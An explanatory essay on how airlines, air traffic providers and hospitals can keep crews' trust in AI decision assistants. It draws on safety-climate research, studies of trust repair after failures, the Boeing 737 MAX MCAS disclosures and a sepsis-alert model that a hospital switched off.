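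Pretending to follow advice is harder to detect than openly refusing it. A pilot who doesn't want the recommended airport could enter a constraint that rules it out, and the log would then show that the pilot accepted the next recommendation. A nurse could acknowledge an alert and carry on as before. Strict rules probably encourage this because they make it harder to refuse openly.

Suppose that pilots refuse 30% of a diversion assistant's advice when it is optional (the figures are again invented). After management requires a reason for each refusal, refusals fall to 10%, but pilots change the inputs beforehand in 25% of cases, up from 5%. The two add up to 35% both times, so a manager who looked only at refusals would mistakenly think the new rule had worked.

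To find out whether suspicion plays a part, the operator could ask all its pilots what they think the assistant is for, then introduce the stricter rule at randomly chosen bases before the others. If changed inputs increase mainly among pilots who think the assistant is there to save money, suspicion is a more likely explanation. If changed inputs increase equally among all pilots, the rule or the advice is probably at fault. Somebody outside management should match the answers with the logs, or pilots will have a good reason not to answer honestly.

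### Reading the override log

An override rate is useful only if the operator also knows how often the overrides were right. Reviewers can check this with a random sample of overrides and acceptances, preferably without knowing which is which. If crews override 870 of 1,000 alerts and the reviewers agree with nearly all of those decisions, the threshold is too low or the alerts are reaching the wrong people. If a third of the overrides were mistakes, crews need training or the alerts need clearer explanations.

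The log also contains clues about how carefully crews decide. If most of them dismiss an alert within a second, they are probably not reading it. If 80% of the written reasons are "clinical judgement" or "operational", giving a reason has become a formality. Large differences between bases or wards may mean that the alert suits the work in some places but not others.

Some failures never appear in the log, so the operator has to search its other records for hazards that triggered no alert, and compare what crews accepted on the screen with what they then did.

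A log with no overrides is a bad sign too. If tests show that 5% of an assistant's recommendations are wrong, and crews have accepted all of the last 400, they have probably followed about 20 wrong ones.

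## Checking whether crews still believe management's safety commitments

By the time crews use an assistant every day, management has usually promised them that the assistant is there for safety, that nobody will misuse its recordings and that they may refuse bad advice. Crews judge these promises by what management does when keeping one costs money. Management should check periodically whether crews still believe the promises, because those who have stopped may keep using the assistant without saying so.

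### How staff work out management's priorities

Much of the research on safety climate builds on the work of Dov Zohar, an Israeli management researcher. He starts from the fact that staff receive many instructions, some of which conflict. Nearly every company says it puts safety first, so staff learn little from hearing their own company say it. They learn more from what managers do when safety conflicts with output. Staff infer what the company will reward from a stable pattern of these decisions rather than from any single one, and they behave accordingly. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) gives the example of a supervisor who tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule.

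They tested the account with 3,952 workers in 36 factories. Workers rated top management and their direct supervisor separately, on 16 statements each. Over the next three months, an inspector audited the hazards in each factory and observers recorded how safely each team worked. Factories whose workers rated top management higher did better in the audit (correlation 0.46), and teams that rated their supervisor higher worked more safely (0.38). Both correlations are moderate, and with only 36 factories, the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.7.

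Top management's reputation seemed to affect how safely people worked only through the supervisor. An airline's head office can therefore promise that pilots may refuse the assistant's advice, and a base manager can undo the promise by complaining about refusals. A survey should ask about the company and the immediate manager separately. (The supervisor may matter less for pilots, who rarely see their manager during a flight, than for nurses on a ward.)

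The factory study gives weaker support to the idea that staff discount what managers say. Its questionnaire covered both what managers say, such as whether top management gives workers a lot of information on safety, and what they do, such as whether top management reacts quickly when somebody reports a hazard. Workers' answers on the two were very closely related, perhaps because managers who act on safety also talk about it, or because workers who like their managers rate them highly on everything. An earlier study of army units by the same researchers gives better support, because leaders' decisions when safety conflicted with the mission predicted how their soldiers saw the safety climate.

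A company can also care strongly about both safety and output. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* warns against treating pressure to produce as simply the opposite of a good safety climate. An operator should therefore ask crews about each separately, since a rise in pressure may show up before belief in the safety commitments falls.

### What crews will watch after the launch

Suppose an airline says it bought a diversion assistant for safety. By Zohar's account, pilots will mostly ignore the launch speech and closely watch four kinds of decision.

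The first sign of management's commitment to safety is what it keeps paying for. Buying the assistant is weak evidence of that commitment, because an airline might buy the same product to save money. Simulator sessions in which pilots practise catching the assistant's errors are stronger evidence, because they cost money and don't make flights cheaper. If the airline replaces those sessions with a 20-minute video in the first bad quarter, but keeps paying for the module that predicts missed connections, pilots will conclude that it puts savings ahead of safety.

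Next comes which faults the airline fixes, and how fast. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Fault | Times reported | Fixed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant overlooks a cheaper airport that was safe to use | 20 | 17 |
| The assistant overstates the safety margin at an airport | 20 | 6 |

Pilots would see that within a month the airline fixes 85% of the faults that cost it money, but only 30% of those that could endanger them. There may be a good reason, since changing the safety calculation takes much more testing than adding an airport to a list. But pilots see only the dates unless somebody explains the reason for them. The airline can also warn pilots about a safety fault on the day it confirms it, or switch off the affected function, without waiting for the fix.

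Pilots will also notice changes in staffing and how management uses any time the assistant saves. If a tower assistant saves a controller ten minutes an hour, management can keep those minutes as a margin for bad days or use them to handle more flights. Adding flights isn't necessarily unsafe, but if management promised a safety benefit, controllers will reasonably ask what happened to it.

The last thing to check is whose judgment prevails when the crew and the assistant disagree. Suppose an assistant recommends 40 arrivals an hour, a controller objects, and the shift supervisor has to decide between them. If the supervisor nearly always backs the assistant when the controller wants fewer arrivals but backs the controller whenever the controller wants more, the supervisor consistently prefers more traffic. Trust in the assistant could explain the first tendency alone, but not both together.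 An air traffic provider can look for this pattern in its own records, and should do so before its controllers do.

### Does keeping promises improve reporting and safety?

Behavioural integrity is how well a leader's deeds match their words, as staff see it. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, studied it in 54 nursing teams at four Belgian hospitals. The sample was 580 nurses and their 54 head nurses, according to Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*. The nurses filled in anonymous paper questionnaires with statements such as "My head nurse always practices the safety protocols he/she preaches". Six months later the researchers looked at treatment errors, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk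 the Safety Talk* (2012).

Teams whose head nurse kept their word gave safety a higher priority. They also had more psychological safety, meaning people felt able to admit mistakes and raise concerns without suffering for it. *Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare* (Ip, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports a link of 0.34 between the head nurse keeping their word and psychological safety. A team one standard deviation higher on the first was typically about a third of a standard deviation higher on the second.

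The results for errors are harder to interpret, because the study counted errors that nurses reported to their head nurse. Teams that put safety first reported fewer errors and may have made fewer. Teams with more psychological safety reported more, which may mean that they hid fewer. A head nurse who keeps promises could therefore improve both safety and honesty without changing the number of reports. The link between putting safety first and reporting fewer errors was stronger in teams with more psychological safety, which makes sense because reports track the real number of errors more closely where people don't hide them.

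Infection Control Today says that the emphasis on safety reduced treatment errors, which goes further than a count of reported errors allows. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed nine studies of psychological safety and patient safety. Five found a significant link, and the review calls the evidence as a whole equivocal, partly because more reports can mean either better or worse care. (The review says that psychological safety went with fewer reported errors in the Belgian study, but the study's own abstract says more.)

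One way around the problem is to ask people both what happened to them and whether they reported it. Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues did this in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*. They surveyed 658 nurses at four American hospitals three times, at six-month intervals, about the nurses' own injuries, such as needlesticks. On average, nurses had reported between 60% and 71% of their injuries to the hospital.

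| Nurse's view at the first survey | Injuries in the next 6 months | Share of them reported | Injuries in the 6 months after that | Share of them reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head nurse's deeds match words on safety | −0.38 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Safe to speak up to the supervisor | −0.16 | 0.39 | −0.15 | 0.23 |

Nurses who thought their head nurse kept promises about safety had fewer injuries afterwards, but reported only a slightly larger share of them. Feeling safe speaking to their supervisor was more strongly correlated with reporting. These figures are all correlations between answers from the same nurses, and someone who dislikes their head nurse may also remember more injuries.

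Fear of consequences also affects reporting outside hospitals. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. In *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses*, psychological safety had the strongest correlation with reporting (0.51) of the factors examined.

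Ip and colleagues describe a study of 1,490 airline crew members in which first officers and flight attendants had much more psychological safety when their leaders invited and valued other people's views. The study isn't about keeping promises, though. A captain can lead this way on any flight, but it is less clear that doing so can make up for a management that breaks its promises about recordings.

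### What an AI assistant might change

None of these studies involved AI, and the surveys about AI described earlier each asked people only once. The three-year study of Auto-GCAS tracked F-16 pilots' trust in the system, but not in their commanders. For now, we have to infer how an assistant affects belief in management from the effects of other changes at work.

The most useful of these is an experiment in a factory that builds large metal structures. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, randomly divided 26 supervisors into two groups. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how much safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to matter to the supervisor in their last conversation. Supervisors in one group had two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, in which they saw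 their own results as a bar chart and set themselves targets. The other supervisors got no feedback until the experiment was over.

| | Feedback: before | Feedback: after | No feedback: before | No feedback: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.64 |

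Safety climate scores rose by about half a point more in the teams whose supervisors got feedback than in the other teams. The audit scores are even stronger evidence, because they came from outside consultants who didn't know which supervisors had received it.

This is compatible with Zohar's own account, even though the supervisors changed what they *said*, because workers heard less about speed as well as more about safety. On a three-point scale, the importance of speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. A supervisor who stops pressing for speed has changed a priority, and workers could see every day whether the change lasted. The supervisors may also have made different decisions, though the researchers didn't record those. The experiment took place in one company, and the last survey came only about two months after it ended, so the improvement may have faded later.

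An assistant can also change what managers talk about, because it produces new figures and managers tend to discuss the figures they have. If a base manager opens every meeting with the share of the assistant's advice that pilots accepted, pilots may decide that the company rewards acceptance, whatever is written in the manual. Opening with the month's best example of a pilot catching bad advice would give the opposite impression. If two short feedback sessions can shift a factory's safety climate within seven months, a new weekly figure could plausibly shift it too, for better or worse.

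### Which comes first?

Suppose a survey finds that pilots who distrust the assistant also distrust management. The assistant may have damaged management's reputation, since an assistant that keeps recommending the cheaper airport gives pilots a reason to think worse of the people who set it up. But the survey finding alone doesn't establish that this happened.

But pilots who already distrusted management may have distrusted anything it bought. They can't see the weights inside the assistant, so they judge it by what they believe about their employer. Or a pay dispute may have made them distrust both. If distrust of management came first, a more accurate assistant will help very little, and the airline should first address its other broken promises.

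Distrust of management and unfixed faults in the assistant can reinforce each other. Pilots who expect management to ignore them don't report faults, so the faults remain, which pilots take as proof that management ignores them. Whichever came first, the quickest way to break this cycle is probably for management to fix some faults that pilots have complained about only to each other.

Repeated surveys can help show whether distrust of a manager leads to injuries or injuries lead to distrust, but they don't always settle the question. In a study of nurses by Halbesleben and colleagues, both directions remain possible. The researchers tested a reverse model, in which injuries made nurses think worse of their head nurse, and it fitted the data poorly. However, they describe it as their baseline model with extra links, which shouldn't normally make the fit worse, yet the measure of misfit rose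 from 152 to 263. The simple correlations are mixed too. From the first survey to the second, ratings of the head nurse's integrity predicted injuries (−0.38) better than injuries predicted ratings (−0.15). From the second to the third, the two correlations were almost equal (−0.17 and −0.20).

An operator that wants a firmer answer has to decide something at random.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
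|---|---|---|
| One survey | Whether people who trust management also trust the assistant | Which belief came first |
| Several surveys of the same people | Which belief tends to change first | Whether something else changed both |
| Bases get the assistant in random order | Whether introducing it changes belief in management | Whether the cause was the assistant or how managers handled it |
| Managers at randomly chosen bases get feedback first | Whether better management changes trust in the assistant | Whether crews trust it for good reasons |

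The last two designs test opposite directions, and an airline with enough bases could use both. It would give managers at half the bases the kind of feedback Zohar and Polachek used, then install the same assistant at every base, in random order. With only four bases, one popular new manager could produce the whole result. An airline shouldn't leave dangerous faults unfixed at some bases to study how pilots react.

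### A before-and-after survey with an unclear answer

Even a well-designed survey may not settle the matter. Suppose an airline asks pilots whether management takes safety seriously, before the assistant arrives and again six months later. On each occasion 400 pilots reply on the fleet with the assistant and 400 on a fleet without it. The replies are anonymous, so the airline treats them as coming from different people each time. These are the percentages who agree (all invented):

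| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet with the assistant | 78% | 70% | −8 |
| Fleet without it | 77% | 76% | −1 |

Agreement fell by 7 points more where pilots had the assistant. To find the margin of error, take each of the four percentages as a fraction *p*, work out *p*(1 − *p*)/400, add the four results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96:

1.96 × √[(0.1716 + 0.2100 + 0.1771 + 0.1824) / 400] ≈ 0.084

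That is about 8 points, but the real effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 1. So the survey doesn't show that the assistant was harmful or that it was harmless, because a 15-point fall fits these answers about as well as a 1-point rise.

Measured agreement fell 8 points on the fleet with the assistant. The margin of error is about 6 points, so agreement there very probably did fall, but it is unclear how much of the fall the assistant caused.

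The airline would need nearly 1,200 replies from each fleet each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 7-point effect. Linking each pilot's two answers would reduce the number needed. If the same 400 pilots on each fleet replied twice, and their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 6 points and a 7-point difference would just exceed it. The airline could also use the full five-point scale, because a pilot who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" has lost some confidence but doesn't change any of the percentages in the table.

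The calculation also assumes that pilots change their minds independently, so the true margin is wider if everyone at a base reacts to the same incident. If the pilots who lost faith in management also stopped answering its surveys, the real fall is larger than 8 points.

The US aviation regulator has had similar practical problems surveying its own safety office. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) reports that 30% of staff responded in 2022 and 37% in 2023, while the country's nuclear regulator gets 70% or more. The office also changed questionnaires, from a general one about organisational culture in 2022 to one about safety in 2023. The second was a better choice, but the change makes it impossible to tell whether the safety culture improved between the two years. An operator should get its main questions right in the baseline survey and keep them unchanged in later ones.

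To save time, the 2023 survey gave each person 20 questions drawn at random from more than 80. Most people finished in under eight minutes. An airline that copied this would get less precise results. If each pilot answered a quarter of the questions, about 100 pilots per fleet would answer each question, and the margin in the example would double to about 17 points, so the airline should ask everyone the few questions that matter most.

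When the answer is unclear, it makes sense to talk to crews. The National Academies report quotes an earlier report that called survey figures "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". That may go a little too far, since this airline wouldn't know that anything had changed without the figures. But hearing ten pilots explain why they no longer agree would be more useful to it than having more precise figures.

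### What crews would count as evidence

If crews judge managers by decisions that cost something, managers can make such decisions deliberately and let crews see them. Some candidates:

- Publish every fault that crews report in the assistant, with the dates of the report and the fix. If there's no fix yet, give the reason.
- Tell the person who reported a fault what happened next, including when the answer is "nothing".
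- Let a crew representative have the assistant switched off while somebody investigates a serious fault. This is more convincing than a promise to listen, because management gives up some control.
- Put the expected cost of refused advice in the budget. A base manager whose results suffer each time a captain chooses the dearer airport has a reason to lean on captains, whatever head office says.
- Protect the hours for training with the assistant when other budgets shrink. If they have to go, say so before crews see the new roster.
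- Ask crews what their managers seem to care about, and show each manager the answers privately.
- Put somebody with recent operational experience on the board that decides about AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* notes that Boeing brought aviation operational experience onto its board after the two 737 Max accidents.

Only the feedback to managers has experimental support, and that comes from a factory. The other measures follow from Zohar's account, so an operator should treat them as reasonable but unproven and check whether they work. The measures also have to reflect how management actually makes decisions. If management publicly turns down one small saving but quietly accepts five serious compromises on safety, crews will remember the compromises.

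Some promises become impossible to keep, for example if a supplier goes bankrupt or a court demands recordings. Management should then tell crews which promise it is breaking and why, before the change takes effect. It will lose some credibility, but much less than if crews find out for themselves.

### Signs that crews have stopped believing

Averages can hide a loss of belief. Suppose two bases both average 3.5 out of 5 on whether management puts safety first. At one, nearly everybody answers 3 or 4, while at the other, half the pilots answer 2 and half answer 5. The second base has a problem, perhaps because two managers there treat refusals differently. Zohar and Luria therefore measure how far people agree as well as their average answer. An operator should do the same, and investigate any base where answers become more spread out.

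A gap between crews' ratings of the company and of their own manager is another warning sign. If crews rate the company well and their manager badly, head office's promises are probably not reaching them. If the ratings are the other way round, the manager may be shielding crews from something head office is doing, and the operator should find out what.

If fault reports about the assistant nearly stop after a year, the assistant may have improved, or crews may have given up on reporting faults. To find out, the operator can pick a fault it knows is still there and compare how many crews encountered it with how many reported it. If 50 crews encountered it and only two reported it, someone should ask the other 48 what happened the last time they reported a fault.

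## Responding when the assistant fails or crews stop trusting it

When an assistant fails, management first has to work out what kind of failure it was. If a diversion assistant misjudged the weather once, a technical correction may be enough. But if it was applying a cost rule that nobody had mentioned to pilots, management also has to explain who knew about the rule and why pilots didn't.

| What happened | What crews may start to doubt | First response |
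|---|---|---|
| The assistant made one wrong call | Whether it is reliable in that situation | Warn crews about the situation and look for the cause |
| It gives many nuisance alerts | Whether an alert means anything | Find the unneeded alerts and remove them |
| An update changed its behaviour | Whether what they have learned about it still holds | Restore the old version if that is safe, or brief crews on every known change |
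| It did something crews weren't told about | Whether management and the supplier are honest | Disclose that function and any others crews don't know about |

One event can fit several rows. For example, an update that adds a cost rule without notice changes the assistant's behaviour, but pilots will also see it as concealment, even if somebody just forgot to write the briefing. Management should then respond to both the change and the perceived concealment.

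Crews may be right to trust an assistant less after a failure. If the assistant is wrong more often than anyone thought, the response to the failure should leave crews trusting it less than before.

### What repairs trust

Trust tends to fall fast, and an explanation may not reduce the drop. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate and rate their trust in it from 1 to 10. Halfway through, the robot declined to help because, unseen by the players, it was getting someone out of the building. Half the players got only the message "I'm busy", and the others got the reason.

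| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Anyone who measured trust only right after the refusal would have concluded that the explanation was useless. But the robot had an excellent reason for refusing, so the result may not apply to a diversion assistant that has a software fault.

Words alone do little to repair trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect of trust repair was so small that Esterwood calls it "not practically meaningful".

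Telling people about a technical fix can have a larger effect. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge a simulated AI that named shapes or animals. It was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, some participants read that the AI's model had been updated, others read an apology, a promise to do better or a denial, and the rest read nothing.

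With no message, better performance restored only part of the lost trust. The update message left trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did, roughly the amount lost through the AI's mistakes. Trust ended above its starting level, although the AI had only gone back to being accurate. Denial did worst. An operator could therefore win back a lot of trust with one sentence about an update, whether or not the update was any good, which is a reason to give crews evidence along with the announcement.

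Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which apologies, explanations and promises all lost their effect as failures accumulated. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that made a promise and broke it lost more trust than one that only apologised. Management should therefore avoid saying that a fault will never happen again, and promise only what it controls, such as a daily report on the investigation.

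These experiments used games and short tasks, and the participants weren't crews who could lose their licences. The F-16 pilots in the Auto-GCAS study had far more at stake, and their trust grew as the saves and fixes accumulated. The evidence favours a repair that crews can check over a well-written apology, though an apology takes little effort and management should make one if it was at fault.

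### Does distrust spread to other systems?

When one AI system fails, people can lose trust in unrelated AI systems. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments in which one AI's harmful behaviour made people think worse of other AIs. In four experiments reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from its mistakes.

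An error in one answer can also make people doubt the same assistant's other answers. When the AI in Pareek and colleagues' experiment got a familiar animal wrong, participants were less likely to accept its answer for the next unfamiliar one. Similarly, if a diversion assistant shows the wrong runway length at their home airport, pilots may doubt its runway data for airports they don't know. That would be sensible if all the data came from the same outdated file, but less so if somebody had mistyped a single entry.

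Experienced operators may be better at judging each system separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports on a simulator study in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each supervised four drones through six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable. This added to the pilots' workload but didn't significantly reduce their trust in the other three. Giving the drones different type names made no clear difference.

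The study's design limits what an airline can learn from it. Mator and Piper write in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* that the faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. Pilots who didn't report the error within 20 seconds heard about it over the headset. So the fault was mild and brief, and the pilots always found out about it. With only 13 pilots, the researchers could also have missed a modest spread of distrust, and Joseph Lyons, who led the study, says that others need to replicate it.

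The result applies poorly to a fleet that runs the same software. Suppose the assistant on one of an airline's 40 aircraft overstates the safety margin at an airport. A damaged sensor would affect only that aircraft, but a software fault would be present in all 40, even if the other 39 haven't yet encountered the conditions that trigger it. In that case, pilots who blamed only the aircraft that failed, as the fighter pilots reasonably did, would be trusting 39 faulty assistants.

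Until the airline knows the cause of such a fault, it should assume that other systems share it. Once it knows the cause, it should tell pilots which other systems use the same software or data and which don't, so that pilots don't reject a reliable assistant because of a faulty one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, isn't AI, but it is the best-known example of automation that pilots weren't told about. It pushes the aircraft's nose down when sensor readings suggest the wings may be about to lose lift. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators believed a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly, according to WCBI's *Audio reveals pilots confronting Boeing after deadly crashes*.

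Pilots knew what to do if the trim system, which helps hold the nose up or down, started moving by itself. KING 5 reports that they train for this and can turn the trim off with two switches. But they didn't know that MCAS existed or could cause this problem. The safety chair of the American Airlines pilots' union wrote that MCAS was in neither the airline's manual nor Boeing's flight crew manual.

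A Southwest Airlines memo said Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals because it worked only in rare conditions, so pilots "should never see" it operate, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Pilots Maintain Boeing Never Warned of System Linked to 737 Crash* (2018). But if a function can move the controls by itself, pilots most need to know about it when it operates unexpectedly, so it belongs even in a manual kept short enough to remember.

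Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX's differences from earlier 737s small. According to a court opinion included in a US Supreme Court filing by Boeing (2025), the company presented the MAX as similar enough for pilots to fly without additional training. Pilots who learned about MCAS only after a crash could easily connect this motive with not having been told earlier.

The unions were furious that Boeing hadn't told pilots about a feature on the 737 MAX. "We did not know this was on the [Boeing 737] MAX models," the president of the Southwest pilots' union said in Anchorage Daily News' *Pilots unions criticize Boeing for withholding safety information* (2018). In late November, American Airlines pilots met a Boeing official, and one told him, "We flat out deserve to know what is on our airplanes." The official said he didn't disagree and that a software change might come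 in as little as six weeks, but that Boeing didn't want to rush it, according to SouthGATV's *Audio reveals pilots angrily confronting Boeing about 737 Max feature*.

Intelligent Aerospace's *Air Lion aftermath* (2018) reports that the same union publicly called the meeting "productive". An operator that relied on that statement alone would have badly misjudged pilots' confidence.

The MAX stayed in service until March 2019, when a second one crashed, this time in Ethiopia. The crash brought the total number of deaths to 346, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the type. Daniel Carey, president of the American pilots' union, later told Congress that the new software was a significant improvement and included many changes his pilots had demanded in November 2018, but he still doubted that the proposed training was adequate.

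The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the main changes. MCAS now compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also complete simulator training. The FAA's administrator, a former airline pilot, flew the modified aircraft before approving it.

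Pilots had asked for better software, disclosure and training, and eventually got some of each. These accounts don't include surveys of pilots' trust before and after the changes, so it is unclear how much each one restored their confidence. The changes also didn't settle the argument about Boeing's honesty. The Southwest pilots' union sued Boeing, and the dispute was still in the courts in October 2025, almost five years after the aircraft returned to service.

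### A sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

An assistant can become unreliable without an update when the conditions around it change. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis-alert model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The model was supplied by Epic, a large maker of electronic health records. Covid-19 had changed the hospital's patients, and a fever indicated bacterial sepsis less often than before.

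The hospital's AI committee made the decision, so it doesn't show how many nurses and doctors were already ignoring the alerts. But those who distrusted the alerts had good reason. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on the same hospital's records from before the pandemic. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it gave alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

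Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The 2021 results therefore shouldn't count against the current version, but the revision alone isn't evidence that it works better. A hospital would have to test the new model on its own patients and show clinicians the results.

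### The first day: suspend or limit, and what to tell crews

The operator should decide before launch who can suspend the assistant, so nobody has to settle that during an emergency. The person chosen shouldn't be responsible for the savings the assistant is meant to deliver.

When an assistant fails, the operator can switch it off or limit its use. Limiting it keeps most of the benefit. If a diversion assistant fails only when its runway data are more than a day old, the airline can block recommendations based on old data and allow the others. But this works only if the airline knows the cause and either the system or the crew can reliably recognise the affected cases. Otherwise, the airline should suspend the assistant. After the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, regulators relied on pilots to recognise the problem and use the existing procedure, and a second 737 MAX crash killed another 157 people.

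Suspending the assistant has its own risks if crews have become used to it. A control tower that has relied on one to sequence aircraft for two years may have to accept fewer flights per hour until controllers are back in practice. Operators should take this into account, but it is also a reason to keep crews practised at working without the assistant, so that they can switch it off if they need to.

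Management then has to choose between telling crews quickly and giving them a complete account. A complete account is less likely to need correcting, and a wrong first explanation can look like a cover-up. But a crew flying tonight can't use a report that arrives in three months, and rumours will spread in the meantime. The best answer is usually a short message on the same day, followed by a full account later. It could read:

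> "Yesterday the assistant recommended an airport whose runway was closed. We don't yet know why, and other aircraft may be affected. Until further notice, check runway status with dispatch before accepting any recommendation. We will send an update by 18:00 tomorrow, even if we have found nothing new."

The message should go to every crew that uses the assistant, including those at bases where nothing has gone wrong. It shouldn't call the event "isolated" unless somebody has checked that it was. The assistant can also show the warning on its own screen. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people rated a robot as more intelligent when it showed full awareness of a planning failure than when it showed none, so admitting a fault needn't make a system look worse.

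If crews have discovered an undisclosed function, management should also ask the supplier to list everything else the assistant can do without being asked, and publish the list. This may reveal embarrassing omissions, but if crews later find another hidden function, they will have little reason to believe anything management said about the first.

### Reconstructing the event and protecting the people who report

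To find out what went wrong, investigators need to know exactly what the assistant showed the crew and when. They should immediately save the software version, settings and input data, because an overnight update could make it impossible to reproduce the advice. If they run the updated version on the same weather data, it may give good advice that the crew never saw.

The supplier knows the software best and can usually find a technical fault fastest, but it also has an interest in finding that the crew misused the assistant. The operator can let the supplier run the technical analysis while somebody independent keeps the original data and checks the conclusions. This independent check would be excessive for a minor nuisance alert, but it is worth the delay if someone could have been hurt or if crews suspect that something is being hidden.

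Investigators also have to decide whether the crew sees the log before giving their account. The log can remind pilots of forgotten details, but they may unknowingly fit their memories to it. It is better to ask for their account first, then show them the log and let them add to what they said. Investigators should tell them in advance that differences between the two are normal, or honest pilots will worry that a memory error looks like a lie. The limits already agreed on who may see recorded data still apply.

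Other crews may have seen the same fault and not reported it. The operator will want their reports, but people who accepted bad advice, or overrode the assistant without explaining why, may be afraid to admit it. According to Flight Safety Foundation, people communicate about risk only if employees and managers trust each other.

An operator can offer protection case by case or announce an amnesty for late reports about the fault. Judging each case makes it easier to deal with somebody who was reckless, but crews have to report before they know how the operator will treat them. An amnesty is clearer and will probably bring in more reports. It should run for a fixed period, say 30 days, and cover both lateness and honest mistakes, within the usual limits of just culture. The rule for decisions to follow or refuse advice should also cover the original crew.

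### Publishing the fix, retraining and measuring again

Once the supplier has a fix, the operator may have to choose between a narrow patch and a new version that improves many things at once. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should stay compatible with what users have learned about when to trust the system. That is a good reason to choose the narrow patch after a failure, even though the new version may be more accurate overall. Crews can learn one change quickly, and the operator can tell more easily whether it worked.

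Crews will expect to see the assistant get the case that went wrong right, but replaying that case isn't enough to demonstrate the fix. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent that moved around a simple grid, then choose whether to keep its updated version. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions in the situation they had just corrected chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw a situation in which the two versions differed most.

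Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so an operator that judged its briefing by a feedback form wouldn't have noticed the difference. The participants weren't experts and little depended on their decisions, but pilots watching a replay of one famous failure could make the same mistake.

When the operator gives crews the usual comparison of old and new versions, it should therefore start with the cases where the two differ most, including any where the new version is worse. A supplier worried about trade secrets can keep its code and method private, since crews mainly need to know what the assistant recommends and how often it is wrong.

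After a serious failure, it is usually better to bring the assistant back in stages than everywhere on the same day. A staged return is slower, and more confusing because different bases have different rules, but it limits the harm if the fix fails and lets the operator compare bases. Crews should practise with the fixed version before they use it in service. The practice should include planted errors, some of them of kinds the fix didn't cover. Otherwise crews may learn only that the old problem has gone.

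Finally, the operator should repeat its baseline survey and its tests of how often crews accept right and wrong advice. A survey in the first week can detect anger and confusion, but Webb and colleagues' results suggest that it may be too early to judge an explanation, so the operator should measure again after perhaps three and twelve months. Trust scores needn't return to their old level if crews' decisions have improved.

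If the tests show that the assistant is no better than crews working without it, the operator should withdraw it. This is easier if management has agreed on the standard beforehand, because after a failure there will always be another update that might solve the problem.

### How a poor response shows up in the data

Acceptance rates can rise when crews who doubt an assistant stop using it. Suppose 100 pilots each consult a diversion assistant equally often. Sixty trust it and accept 95% of its advice, while forty have doubts and accept 60%, so the overall rate is 81%. After a badly handled failure, the forty doubters stop consulting it. The rate rises to 95%, and a manager who looks only at that figure will think trust has recovered. The operator should also track how often crews consult the assistant when they have a reason to, and how many never consult it.

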